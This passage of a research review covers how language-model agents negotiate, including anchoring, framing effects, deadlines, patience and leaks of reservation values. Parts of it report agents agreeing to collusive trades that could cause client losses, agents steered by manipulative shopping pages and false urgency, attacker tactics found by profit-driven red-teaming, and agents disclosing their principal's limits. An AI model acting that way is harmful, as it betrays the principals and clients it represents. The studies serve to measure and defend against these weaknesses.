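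In one published transcript that fits this picture, two copies of Claude Opus 4.7 bargained over a loaf of bread without knowing each other's limits. The buyer reasoned privately that it should open low, near the seller's likely range, and bid $1.50. The seller planned to anchor by opening near the top of the buyer's possible range, and asked for $3.20. They settled on $2.30 in the fourth round, five cents below the midpoint of their openings. The seller's limit was $1.32 and the buyer's was $2.64, so the seller captured about three quarters of the surplus. This transcript is only an illustration, and other negotiations may have gone differently.

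To test whether ignorance itself gives a side more power, researchers could have a program make the same sequence of offers to every model while they vary the prompt's description of the opponent. If the price depends only on the offers, meeting halfway is probably enough to explain the results. If the model concedes more when the prompt describes the opponent as uninformed, it is responding to something other than the offers, such as the risk that the opponent will wrongly hold out.

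### Round-number openings

A model's opening offer can also follow a habit. When Ríos and colleagues varied the seller's cost, the opening prices of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro still bunched at 50 and other multiples of 5. This suggests that the models favoured familiar numbers over prices worked out from the cost.

This makes it harder to justify a strong response to the opening offer as a reasonable inference. If a seller asks for 50 whether its object cost 22 or 38, a buyer can infer little about the seller's limit from that price. A buyer that meets the seller only once cannot know that the seller prices this way, but a firm that bargains with the same model thousands of times can learn it.

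Such a firm could also plan its reply in advance. If a seller opens at 50 and then splits the difference, the formula above gives the reply needed for any target price. The firm would reply with 35 to finish at 40, or with 20 to finish at 30. Ríos and colleagues suggest that this regularity might be exploitable, but they did not test this.

A habitual opening can cost the seller money even if nobody exploits it deliberately. If a seller's cost is 40 and it opens at 50, it can capture at most a quarter of the surplus from a buyer who would have paid 80. But opening at the same price whatever its cost helps keep the seller's limit secret.

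## Gains, losses and the way stakes are described

A high opening offer may carry real information about the other side's limit, so it is hard to tell whether a negotiator influenced by it is biased or making a sensible inference. Changing only whether outcomes are described as gains or losses is a cleaner test of bias, because a negotiator has little reason to choose differently when the outcomes and their probabilities stay the same.

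Prospect theory explains why people often do. It holds that people value an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, such as what they have now or what they expected to get. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on this by having 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. They fitted a value function to each student's choices, and the median results were:

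v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

The exponent is below 1, so each extra dollar gained or lost matters a little less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 makes a loss count more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. The table applies the formulas to a choice between a sure 50 and an even chance of 100.

| Outcomes | Value of the sure option | Value of the gamble | Better option |
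|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 31.3 | ½ × 57.5 = 28.8 | Sure gain |
| Losses | −70.4 | ½ × −129.5 = −64.7 | Gamble |

This assumes that people weight outcomes by their actual probabilities. The full theory adds that people give an even chance a weight of less than one half, which strengthens both preferences. The students' answers fit the pattern. At the median, they valued an even chance of winning $100 at $36, and found an even chance of losing $100 as bad as losing $42 for certain.

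The same choice can arise in a sale. Suppose a seller with a limit of $200 asks for $300, and the buyer makes a final offer of $250. If the seller refuses, there is an even chance that the buyer pays $300 or the sale falls through. A seller that compares the outcomes with its limit sees a sure gain of $50 or an even chance of gaining $100, and accepts. A seller that compares them with its asking price sees a sure loss of $50 or an even chance of losing $100, and refuses. Both options are worth the same on average, so the seller's choice depends only on the reference point.

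The loss factor does not contribute to this reversal, because it multiplies both options equally. It matters when a negotiator trades a loss on one term for a gain on another. The students needed a possible gain of about $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100. A negotiator with similar preferences who sees a concession on delivery as a loss may demand a price gain worth about twice as much.

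People who see their concessions as losses tend to concede less and reach fewer agreements. If models behave the same way, a buyer could profit by describing its offer to the seller's agent as a gain compared with no sale and never mentioning the asking price. A seller could instead tell its agent to treat every dollar below the asking price as a loss, at the risk of more failed negotiations.

### Safe options and gambles

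Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, collected 11,519 choices from six models that answered without a reasoning step. Each scenario put 600 units at risk: people in an outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, municipal equipment in a storm or hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option saved one third for certain. The risky option saved either everything or nothing, and the chance of saving everything was one in three in two scenarios and 10% to 50% in the others. Every scenario had a gain version ("200 people are saved for certain") and a loss version ("400 people will die for certain").

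In three conditions, a model could read up to two, three or four of seven information cards before choosing. The cards covered subjects such as cost, reliability and the worst case. In a fourth condition, the model saw no cards. The table shows how often each model chose the safe option without cards, and how the gap between the two wordings changed when cards were available. The researchers calculated the gaps from unrounded figures.

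| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

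Without cards, models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording than under gain wording. This inconsistency is the evidence of bias. Always gambling would not have been a mistake, because neither option was clearly better on the facts given.

Reading two cards reduced the gap in every model, but it is hard to attribute this to the information alone. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, and the models usually opened the ones about its reliability and worst case. A model that had leaned towards gambling under loss wording therefore read reasons to play safe, which could shrink its gap without making it less sensitive to wording. The cards also described outcomes both as kept and as lost, which may have helped cancel the original frame. The prompt changed too, because a model with cards had to choose which to read before it answered.

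Comparing two cards with four avoids the last problem. With four cards, the gap was smaller for four models but larger for Qwen3 235B (by 8 points) and GPT-4o mini (by 30), so giving a model more to read does not reliably shrink the gap. It may help even less in a negotiation, where the counterparty writes much of what the agent reads and can choose facts that favour its side.

Small changes of wording also mattered. Without cards, the gap varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model, across the original scenarios and two paraphrases of each. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all the framing effect that remained with the cards came from the outbreak scenario worded as deaths, which resembles a famous textbook problem. A result from one such scenario may be weak evidence of how the same model would treat a discount.

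### When only the risk is reworded

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios to study a different kind of framing. In each, someone asks whether to take a consequential step, such as a medical treatment, an investment or a legal claim. The gain version of each scenario gave the chance of success, for instance 60%, and the loss version gave the chance of not succeeding, 40%. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain.

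The answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of 6,644 cases, almost always to or from "uncertain". It switched between yes and no in only 0.63% of cases. The most common change was from uncertain under gain wording to no under loss wording (1,301 cases), followed by yes to uncertain (681). These two made up 92% of the changes, and in both, loss wording made the model less favourable to acting.

Randomness explains only a small part of this. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, answers differed between frames 34% of the time, compared with 7% when the same prompt was run twice. Stating both probabilities cut the 34% rate to 6.7%. Asking the model to work out the missing probability and ignore the wording cut it only to 22.8%.

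It is unclear how these changes would affect a negotiation. An agent facing a final offer has to accept it or walk away, and nobody knows which a model that answered "uncertain" would choose. An agent with more time could make a counteroffer or ask its principal, so more "uncertain" answers might only cause delay.

The two studies also suggest that loss wording can make a negotiator either more or less willing to take risks. In the outbreak scenario, it made the safe option a certain loss, and the models gambled more. In the advice scenarios, it drew attention to the chance that a risky step would fail, and the models became more cautious. A buyer who wants a seller to settle might therefore describe its offer as a certain gain and a refusal as a 40% risk of no sale. This is an inference from single choices, and neither study tested it in bargaining.

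### Models that reason first

Models trained to reason may be much less susceptible to framing. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models and 360 people on choices built from three pairs of gambles. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were largely insensitive to gain and loss framing and usually chose the option with the higher average payoff. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were highly sensitive to framing, more so than the people.

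Gemini 2.5 Pro was also tested in the advice study, where it changed its answer in 33% of cases, as did GPT-5, another reasoning model. The results probably differ between the studies because the tasks do. Ge and colleagues gave models either exact payoffs and probabilities or a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes, so a model could calculate or estimate which option was better. The advice scenarios rarely gave enough information to calculate an answer. Ge and colleagues also counted a model as consistent if its preference reversed when amounts won became amounts lost, which is a different test from describing one outcome in two ways.

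Bargaining is closer to the advice scenarios because a seller can calculate its profit at $250 but has to guess how likely the buyer is to walk away. Reasoning should help most when the decision needs only arithmetic, such as checking whether a price is above the seller's limit, and less when it depends on that guess.

Asking models how they feel about gains and losses is a poor substitute for observing their choices. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), ten models rated their feelings about winning and losing money. The paper reports that the curve relating money to feeling largely disappeared when the models could use comparative ratings as reference points, and that the ratings did not fully match the models' choices.

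### Wording inside a negotiation

No published experiment appears to have changed only the gain or loss wording while two models bargained over a price. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) comes closest, with a simulation in which a counterparty repeatedly asked a trading agent to join collusive trades that could cause losses for clients. The agent agreed to 15 of 60 requests under loss wording and 6 of 60 under gain wording. The difference was largest early on, but every run presented the requests in the same order, so the effect of the wording may have faded or the later requests may have been harder to accept.

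Loss wording made this agent more compliant, though it makes human negotiators less so. The result doesn't contradict prospect theory, since collusion is also a risky choice, but it is a good reason not to assume that telling an agent to avoid losses will make it bargain harder.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. A program could make identical offers to every agent, while the prompt gives all the agents the same limits but asks some to maximise net profit and others to minimise expenses. Researchers could then compare the two groups' concessions and how often they reach a deal. A second version could keep the agents' instructions the same and reword only the counterparty's messages.

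### Owners, buyers and sellers

Ownership can also make a concession feel like a loss. People usually ask more to sell an object than they would pay to buy it, which psychologists call the endowment effect. In a negotiation, this effect would raise the seller's demands and make deals harder to reach.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found the reverse in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model that gave lower selling prices than buying prices for the same objects. Other reasoning models showed similar trends, and the pattern persisted when the task was described differently. Qwen3-4B also showed little loss aversion in gambles that mixed gains with losses. Tak and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness leads models to quote fair prices even when a higher one would serve them better.

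These were single valuations without a counterparty. If the pattern carried over to bargaining, model sellers would give away more than model buyers, and some results are consistent with this. GPT-4 and its contemporaries did better as buyers in the ZUP game, and Cosentino and colleagues found that sellers in their car negotiations were more accommodating overall.

Some other models show no such weakness as sellers. In the supply-contract self-play of Liang and Xu, buyers took an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. When the most capable models from different providers negotiated with each other, Google's captured 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Qwen's captured only 27% as a seller. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) reports that the size of the role effect also varies with the language of the negotiation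 for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5.

Ríos and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each negotiate against itself as the surplus, the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits, grew from 10 to 90 ZUPs. Sellers did better when the surplus was small and buyers did better when it was large. The advantage shifted at about 50 ZUPs for Claude and 65 for Gemini. The researchers suggest that Gemini places a higher subjective value on the object when it is the seller, which would be an endowment effect like the one seen in humans.

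A simpler explanation may be that sellers cannot see the buyer's limit. Both models often open at 50. If the buyer's limit rises from 60 to 100 and the seller still opens at 50, the buyer keeps most of the extra surplus. Gemini's later tipping point could then reflect higher openings or slower concessions rather than a special attachment to the object.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the words "buyer" and "seller", because roles in these games also determine what each side knows, who speaks first or what each side is rewarded for. Liang and Xu cite a 2025 study by Liu and Ning that comes closer. In that study, changing how the prompt described roles and relationships changed how models divided surplus between supply-chain partners. A model that negotiates well as a buyer may do poorly as a seller, so a firm choosing an agent has reason to test it in the role it will play.

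### The size of the sums

Early models also responded to the size of the stakes. Bianchi and colleagues tested GPT-4 in a version of the ultimatum game. One player holds a sum of money and proposes how to divide it, and the two can exchange several offers. If they never agree, both get nothing. As the sum grew, the first player kept a larger fraction of it, reaching almost 79% of $10 billion.

The second player still received about $2.1 billion in that case, and the researchers suggest that it accepted because the amount was so large. People similarly almost stop rejecting offers in the classical one-offer game when the stakes are high enough. The value function above does not predict this by itself, because multiplying every amount by the same number in a power function leaves the preferred option unchanged. A better explanation may be that a player will give up a few dollars, but not billions,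 to refuse an unfair split.

Stronger models seem to bargain more consistently, at least at ordinary prices. Bergemann and colleagues sorted their Craigslist and Amazon negotiations into five groups by each side's limit. As a buyer, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took between 44% and 50% of the surplus in every group, and Gemini 2.5 Pro took between 42% and 48%. DeepSeek-V3 was less consistent as a seller, and its share fell from 55% in the cheapest group to 45% in the most expensive. The groups contain different products, so this comparison is less controlled than one that multiplies every amount in the same game. The prices were also nowhere near $10 billion, and the newer models might still accept lopsided splits of very large sums.

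## Deadlines, urgency and patience

Negotiators can face several kinds of time pressure that are easy to confuse. A seller whose warehouse lease ends on Friday faces real pressure, because waiting leaves it worse off. A buyer who says an offer expires tonight, but would make the same offer tomorrow, has invented the deadline. A firm can also create pressure through its own agent's prompt, by telling the agent to treat delay as harmful whether or not it is. An agent may handle one of these well and another badly. It could also miss a real deadline because it doesn't notice time passing, yet give in to an invented one.

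### Keeping track of a real deadline

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), two copies of a model negotiated a job offer within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The offer covered seven terms, such as salary, start date and vacation, and each side had a private table of points for every option. The tables differed, so both sides could gain if each conceded on terms that mattered more to the other. Either side could walk away and take an outside option worth 4,500 points. To imitate speech, the program counted each message against the deadline at 150 words per minute. The models could not see a clock.

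In one condition, the prompt gave the total time once, at the start. In the other, each incoming message also began with the time left, such as "137 seconds left". OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) without this countdown and 97 of 300 (32%) with it. The countdown raised the deal rate from 0% to 8% when the total time was 240 seconds, from 1% to 33% when it was 300 and from 11% to 56% when it was 360.

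The same model reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations when the limit was on messages instead of time, even with only five messages, so poor bargaining skill does not explain the failures under time limits. The timed negotiations without a countdown lasted 6.7 messages on average, which was usually enough to reach a deal.

The countdown hardly changed the offers. With or without it, first offers were worth about 20,000 points to the two sides combined, and last offers about 19,500. But for an offer of the same value under the same time limit, the odds of acceptance were about six times as high with the countdown. Without it, the models kept haggling over offers they would probably have accepted if they had known how little time was left.

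In another condition, each message began with a note that the deadline was approaching and the model should act with urgency, but the note didn't say how much time was left. This produced more deals overall than the countdown did, with the clearest advantage at 360 seconds. Not knowing the time was therefore only part of the problem. The model also seems to have had trouble using the number of seconds left to decide when to stop haggling. The reminder made that decision easier because it was partly an instruction.

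### Differences between models

Sehgal and colleagues repeated the main test with other models. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal, averaged over the three time limits, and the number of messages the two sides sent when there was no countdown.

| Model | Told the limit once | Told the time left each turn | Messages, no countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% | 5.8 |
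| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 31.3% | 31.7% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0% | 32.3% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0.0% | 3.7% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, extra-high reasoning | 0.0% | 1.3% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0.0% | 3.0% | 1.9 |

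Five of the ten differences are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The bottom six rows are too close to zero to show much about whether those models can track time. All six configurations sent very few messages. GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B with reasoning spent much of their time on hidden reasoning. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning wrote messages of more than 200 words, which took over 80 seconds each, so fewer than three fit within a 240-second limit.

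Sehgal and colleagues suggest that Claude's main problem may have been a lack of strategic skill. Its long messages are at least as plausible an explanation, although a model aware of the time would presumably have written shorter ones. Deals were also very rare in a second, harder hiring scenario, where GPT-5.1-chat-latest never reached one without the countdown and reached one at most 5% of the time with it.

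The countdown still had an effect when the researchers removed the artificial speaking delay and shortened the time limits to keep the task hard. It mattered most when time was tight but a deal was still possible. With a 30-second limit, it raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's deal rate from 1% to 84%. With 60 seconds, it raised the rate from 83% to 96%, and with 120 seconds or more, the rate was close to 100% with or without it.

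In May 2026, the researchers tried two more prompts on three of the models. One repeated the total time limit every turn, to test whether the model had lost track of it. The other told the model to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before acting. The deal rates had drifted since the first experiments, so the table compares each prompt with new runs of the original conditions.

| Model | New prompt | Told the limit once | With new prompt | Told the time left |
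|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Repeat the total limit | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Repeat the total limit | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Repeat the total limit | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Estimate the time | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Estimate the time | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Estimate the time | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

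Repeating the time limit helped little. Estimating the time helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than the countdown did, so that model could apparently keep rough track of time when told to. Estimating did not help GPT-5-mini. Without the speech delay, GPT-5-mini reached a deal at least 95% of the time under the original prompt but only 21% to 60% when it had to estimate. Estimating may itself have used up time. A firm can easily give its agent a clock, but these results suggest testing the exact prompt as well.

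### More deals are not worse deals

An agent that accepts more readily under time pressure may be avoiding a wasteful failure rather than giving in. With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the last offers were on average worth more than twice as much to both sides combined as their outside options. Most failures to agree therefore wasted value, and agents recovered some of it when they had a countdown.

For Qwen3-8B, however, the countdown lowered the average joint value of its last offers, from about 9,100 points to 6,500 without reasoning and from about 19,100 to 17,100 with reasoning. The deal rate barely changed without reasoning and rose only from 0% to 3% with reasoning.

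Joint value also does not measure how the two sides divided the points. Both copies had the same information about time, so the experiment could not show whether one side can exploit the other's poor sense of it. A better test would show the clock to only one side. That side could wait until there was time for only one more message and then make a lopsided offer. The side without a clock might reject it as if more offers were coming, which would hurt both sides, or accept it because the other side says time is up.

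### Invented deadlines

In a test case from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a software vendor pushes an end-of-quarter discount that "expires tonight". The agent's principal is willing to pay the standard price of $36,000 a year but wants 30 days for a security review before signing. The agent fails if it signs that night, makes a softer commitment or agrees to a shorter review.

The right answer is clear in this case because the principal has already decided to let the discount lapse. Otherwise it depends on how likely the offer is to expire. Suppose that accepting now would gain the principal $50. Waiting would gain $70 if the offer is still open, and nothing if it has gone. The agent should accept if the chance of expiry is above

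1 − 50/70 ≈ 29%

A negotiator can therefore reasonably give some weight to a claimed deadline. The error is believing the claim too readily, and a counterparty exploits this by making a false deadline seem likely enough to act on.

The most controlled test of false urgency in bargaining is Liu (2026), *Faithful Delegates?*, in which a scripted counterparty claimed that its offer was about to expire when its offers in fact kept improving. Across 17 open-weight models, the claim had no measurable effect on how often the agent reached the right outcome without breaching a duty to its principal (p = 0.75) or on how often it breached one (p = 0.25). However, an agent that accepted an early offer because of the false deadline would still have passed if the price was within its instructions. The result is therefore good evidence that false urgency did not push these models into forbidden deals,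 but it doesn't rule out worse prices. The models also ran with little or no reasoning, and none was a leading closed model.

Models are more susceptible when they shop on web pages. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested six agents on 80 tasks whose pages used countdown timers, claims of limited stock and similar pressure. The pages steered agents to the outcome the pages' designer wanted between 50% of the time (Claude Sonnet 4 and o3) and 87.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), compared with 22.7% for people. When the manipulation was removed from the full set of tasks, the agents almost never failed. The researchers used feedback from an agent's attempts to build the tasks, which may exaggerate the gap between agents and people.

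Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, asked 17 models to choose between two products and added a short message to one. One of the ten messages said the product was available for only the next hour. When the products had the same price and rating, every message shifted the average choice significantly, but a false deadline then only breaks a tie and may not harm the principal. GPT-5 was 53 percentage points more likely to pick the product with a message when price and rating matched, but only 13 points more likely when they could differ. These figures average over all ten messages, so the effect of the deadline alone could be smaller or larger.

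Programs that search for profitable tactics also learn to invent urgency. Sellers that *EvoEmo* (2025) optimised for profit threatened to raise the price unless the buyer committed within five rounds. In *Profit is the Red Team* (2026), an attacker trying to rent a computer chip for a day opened at $20, rejected a price of $65 and offered $23, adding that it had to decide that day because another offer would soon expire. These examples are weak evidence that urgency itself works, because the attacker combined it with a very low anchor and a claimed alternative, and a search for profit can keep tactics that don't affect profit.

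The results from shopping and bargaining may differ because of the models, how the claim appears or what the researchers measured. The urgency reminder in the hiring experiment gives some reason to suspect that bargaining models are susceptible too. It appeared at the start of the counterparty's message and raised the deal rate, although it gave no information about the time left. Perhaps a counterparty could get the same effect by writing such a line itself. But those models had been told about a real deadline, and Sehgal and colleagues did not test the reminder without one.

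### What patience is worth

Rubinstein's model of alternating offers gives the exact split of a fixed sum between two sides, with the more patient side getting more. The sides take turns proposing how to divide the sum. Each has a discount factor, which is the value it places now on receiving 1 in the next round. With a discount factor of 0.9, a side loses 10% of the value by waiting one round. Both sides know both factors, and they can bargain forever.

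Call the two discount factors d₁ and d₂. Let x be the share that side 1 keeps when it makes the offer, and y the share that side 2 keeps when it does. Side 2 can reject side 1's offer and get y in the next round, which is worth d₂y now. Side 1 should offer exactly that much, so 1 − x = d₂y. By the same argument, 1 − y = d₁x. Solving the two equations gives the formula that *Information Bargaining* (2025) states for the share of whoever moves first:

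x = (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂)

| First side's factor | Second side's factor | First side's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.00 |

When both sides are patient, moving first gives little advantage and the split is nearly equal. If the side that moves second is impatient, it gets very little, because it loses so much by rejecting an offer.

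It is therefore rational to concede more to an opponent who really is patient, but this gives impatient opponents a reason to lie. Suppose a buyer with a discount factor of 0.9 moves first against a seller whose true factor is 0.5. If the buyer knows the seller's factor, it offers the seller 9% of the surplus. If the seller convincingly claims a factor of 0.9, the buyer offers 47%. The seller accepts at once, so there is no delay that could expose the lie.

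A careful buyer would give a claim of patience little weight without other evidence. When people negotiate, holding out for weeks is some evidence of patience, because delay hurts an impatient side more. Between two models, a round may take seconds, so holding out for several rounds is very little evidence of patience.

The last row of the table describes an exploding offer that the other side believes. If a refusal ends the negotiation, the second side's next round is worth nothing, and in theory the first side can take everything. By contrast, a buyer that reveals its own hurry by saying it needs to decide today signals a low discount factor and should get a worse price, unless it can also point to a good alternative, as the chip renter did.

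### How models respond to stated patience

Liang and Xu put discount factors into the prompts of their supply-contract negotiations and told both sides both values. When the buyer's factor was 0.4 and the seller's 0.9, buyers got 40.2% of the surplus on average. With the factors reversed, they got 70.9%. Theory predicts about 13% and 91%. The buyer's share moved in the predicted direction, but by only about 31 points instead of 78, and both results were closer to an equal split than predicted.

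The analysis considered four factors in how the two sides divided the surplus: patience, demand, who opened and the model's capability tier. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation they explained, but together they explained only 15.4% of the total. The analysis left out the model's provider, which also made a large difference to the buyer's share.

The models also took longer to settle than the discount factors in their prompts justified. A buyer with a factor of 0.4 that settles in the third round instead of the first keeps 16% of the deal's value. Negotiations between such a buyer and a patient seller still averaged 2.6 rounds, compared with 3.4 when both sides had a factor of 0.9. The average in the theoretical benchmark is about 1.25. When the prompt didn't mention discounting, the average rose to 4.0. The models seem to treat a discount factor as a hint to hurry, without fully working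 out how much value they lose each round.

### Choosing an agent's patience

A human negotiator's patience depends on what they actually lose by waiting. A firm can instead prompt its agent with any discount factor, whether or not it reflects what the firm loses from delay. Liang and Xu tested factors of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for one side while the other kept 0.9, then valued the results using the discount factor they assumed the principal really had.

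| Real factor | Principal | Models that did best on average with the true factor | Models that did best with another factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Seller | 9 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Buyer | 4 | 5 with a lower one |
| 0.7 | Seller | 2 | 7 with a higher one |
| 0.7 | Buyer | 4 | 3 with a higher one, 2 with a lower one |

In both seller rows, most or all models did best with the most patient prompt available, so the advice for sellers is more consistent than it first appears. A seller whose real factor was 0.9 could not overstate its patience, because 0.9 was the highest factor tested.

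Buyers sometimes gained when their agents were prompted to be less patient than the buyers really were. When the buyer's real discount factor was 0.9, giving the agent a factor of 0.7 instead earned the buyer an average of 278 more with GPT-4o-mini and 234 more with GPT-5-mini. The two sides together could expect to make at most about 2,160 from a contract when demand was high and 960 when it was low. A less patient agent may settle sooner, which can be worth more than a slightly better price. These gains are probably overestimates, since picking the best of three noisy averages after the fact favours lucky results.

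The counterparty's prompt always contained the same factor as the agent's, so a higher factor could help by making the agent hold out or by making the counterparty expect it to. In a real market, a firm controls only its own agent's prompt and would have to persuade the other side that its agent is patient. Liang and Xu leave the case of undisclosed patience to future work.

Some existing benchmarks could help fill this gap. *GLEE* (2024) includes bargaining games like Rubinstein's and varies whether each player knows the other's discount factor and whether the players can write messages. Adding false claims of patience would test how easily they mislead a model. In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues hide the simulated counterparty's urgency and score how accurately the agent infers it from prices and messages.

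An agent also benefits from hiding its own real deadline. In Liu's benchmark, if the agent reveals a deadline, a weak alternative or eagerness, the counterparty concedes at most half of the surplus above the principal's limit. Models revealed at least one such weakness in 0% to 13% of their negotiations.

### Compared with people

Models resemble people most closely in how they respond to patience. A 2020 analysis of over 25 million eBay negotiations, which Bergemann and colleagues cite, found that more patient buyers paid lower prices. Models also reward patience, provided the prompt states it as a fact. The eBay sellers weren't given a number for the buyer's patience, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether models can detect patience for themselves.

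Responses to deadlines are harder to compare. People often settle at the last moment, and they fail to reach a deal more often when time is shorter. The models also failed more often under shorter limits, but many of them failed even when there was enough time for a deal. Sehgal and colleagues had no human participants, so it is unclear how well people would do if they heard the time limit once, could not see a clock and lost time for every word. They might also do badly, though they would probably reach a deal more than 4% of the time.

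At least some small, older models also pace their concessions differently from people. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people and models negotiating a price between $225,000 and $235,000 by exchanging offers without messages. People conceded in bursts, scoring about 0.36 to 0.49 on the study's measure of burstiness, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.19 and tended to give in early. GPT-4.1-nano's pacing was closer to people's.

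The models behave most like people when the prompt states how much time is left or what they lose by waiting. They are much less reliable when they have to notice time passing, and the shopping experiments suggest they can be rushed more easily than people.

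## How agents reveal their reservation value

An agent weakens its principal's position by showing that it is in a hurry, but it can give away the whole surplus by revealing its limit, because the counterparty can then hold out for a price just short of that limit. It can reveal the limit by stating it in a message or by making a series of offers from which the counterparty can work it out.

### Stating the limit

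The most detailed measurements of stated limits come from SovereignNegotiation-Bench, where Liu also tested false deadlines. It contains 252 situations, such as a refund, a salary negotiation or the sale of a used item, each in seven versions with different counterparty tactics. In one situation, Ethan owes a hospital $5,450. His agent may agree to pay up to $2,650 without asking, must ask before agreeing to anything between $2,650 and the limit of $3,600, and must never agree to more.

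Programs play both Ethan and the hospital. Ethan's program answers the agent's private questions and approves any offer within the limit. In 30% of situations, it also tightens the limit in the third turn. The hospital's program starts with a poor offer and closes a fixed fraction of the gap to its best terms each time the agent refuses. Those terms improve if the agent sends useful evidence, such as an itemised bill with a duplicated charge. If the agent reveals the limit, the hospital's program offers exactly that amount and stops conceding.

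A message counts as a disclosure if one sentence contains both the limit and words that mark it as a limit, such as "the lowest we can accept is $425". Simply proposing $425 or repeating the counterparty's offer does not count. The rule misses paraphrases, and Liu did not check its results by hand, so the rates are approximate and probably too low.

The 17 open-weight models stated their limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. The table compares ten of these models.

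| Model | Stated the limit | Agreed to terms worse than the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 2% | 1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6% | 1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 17% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 33% | 5% |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 48% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 52% | 2% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 74% | 3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 80% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2% | 26% |

Sixteen of the 17 models stated the limit more often than they broke it. The exception was Qwen3.5 0.8B, the smallest Qwen model tested. A firm that checked only whether its agent's deals stayed within the limit would therefore miss the more common failure.

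The sample prompt that Liu published forbids the agent to exceed Ethan's limit but never tells it to keep the figure secret, so the agents that revealed it were not disobeying an instruction. A human agent would probably keep the limit secret without being told. The agents also seem to have volunteered most of the disclosures. None of the six hostile tactics changed the average disclosure rate by more than three percentage points compared with a cooperative counterparty. One tactic, which sometimes included a direct question about the limit, raised the rate by only one point.

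Larger models were not reliably better at concealing their reservation values. Disclosure tended to fall with size among five sizes of Gemma 4 and rose slightly with size among six sizes of Qwen3.5, but neither trend was statistically significant. These runs did not use reasoning, which may have made careless statements more likely.

### What one sentence costs

Liu scored each deal from 0, for terms exactly at the agent's limit, to 1, for the best terms the agent could reach without breaching a duty. A failure to agree also scored 0. A simple rule-based agent sent evidence, asked for a supervisor when necessary and never revealed its limit. It averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit and changed nothing else in its strategy, its average fell to 0.00.

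The sentence also reduced the share of scenarios ending in a deal from 82% to 60%, probably because the principal sometimes tightened the limit later while the counterparty kept offering the old limit.

Liu repeated the test with two language models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5 4B. Only the counterparty saw the added sentence, so the model was not told that its limit had been disclosed. In scenarios where both versions ended in a deal and the model had not revealed the limit itself, the score fell by 0.30 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen. Over all scenarios with a possible deal, it fell by 0.21 and 0.12. These falls are smaller largely because the models had often revealed the limit already, so the added sentence gave the counterparty no new information.

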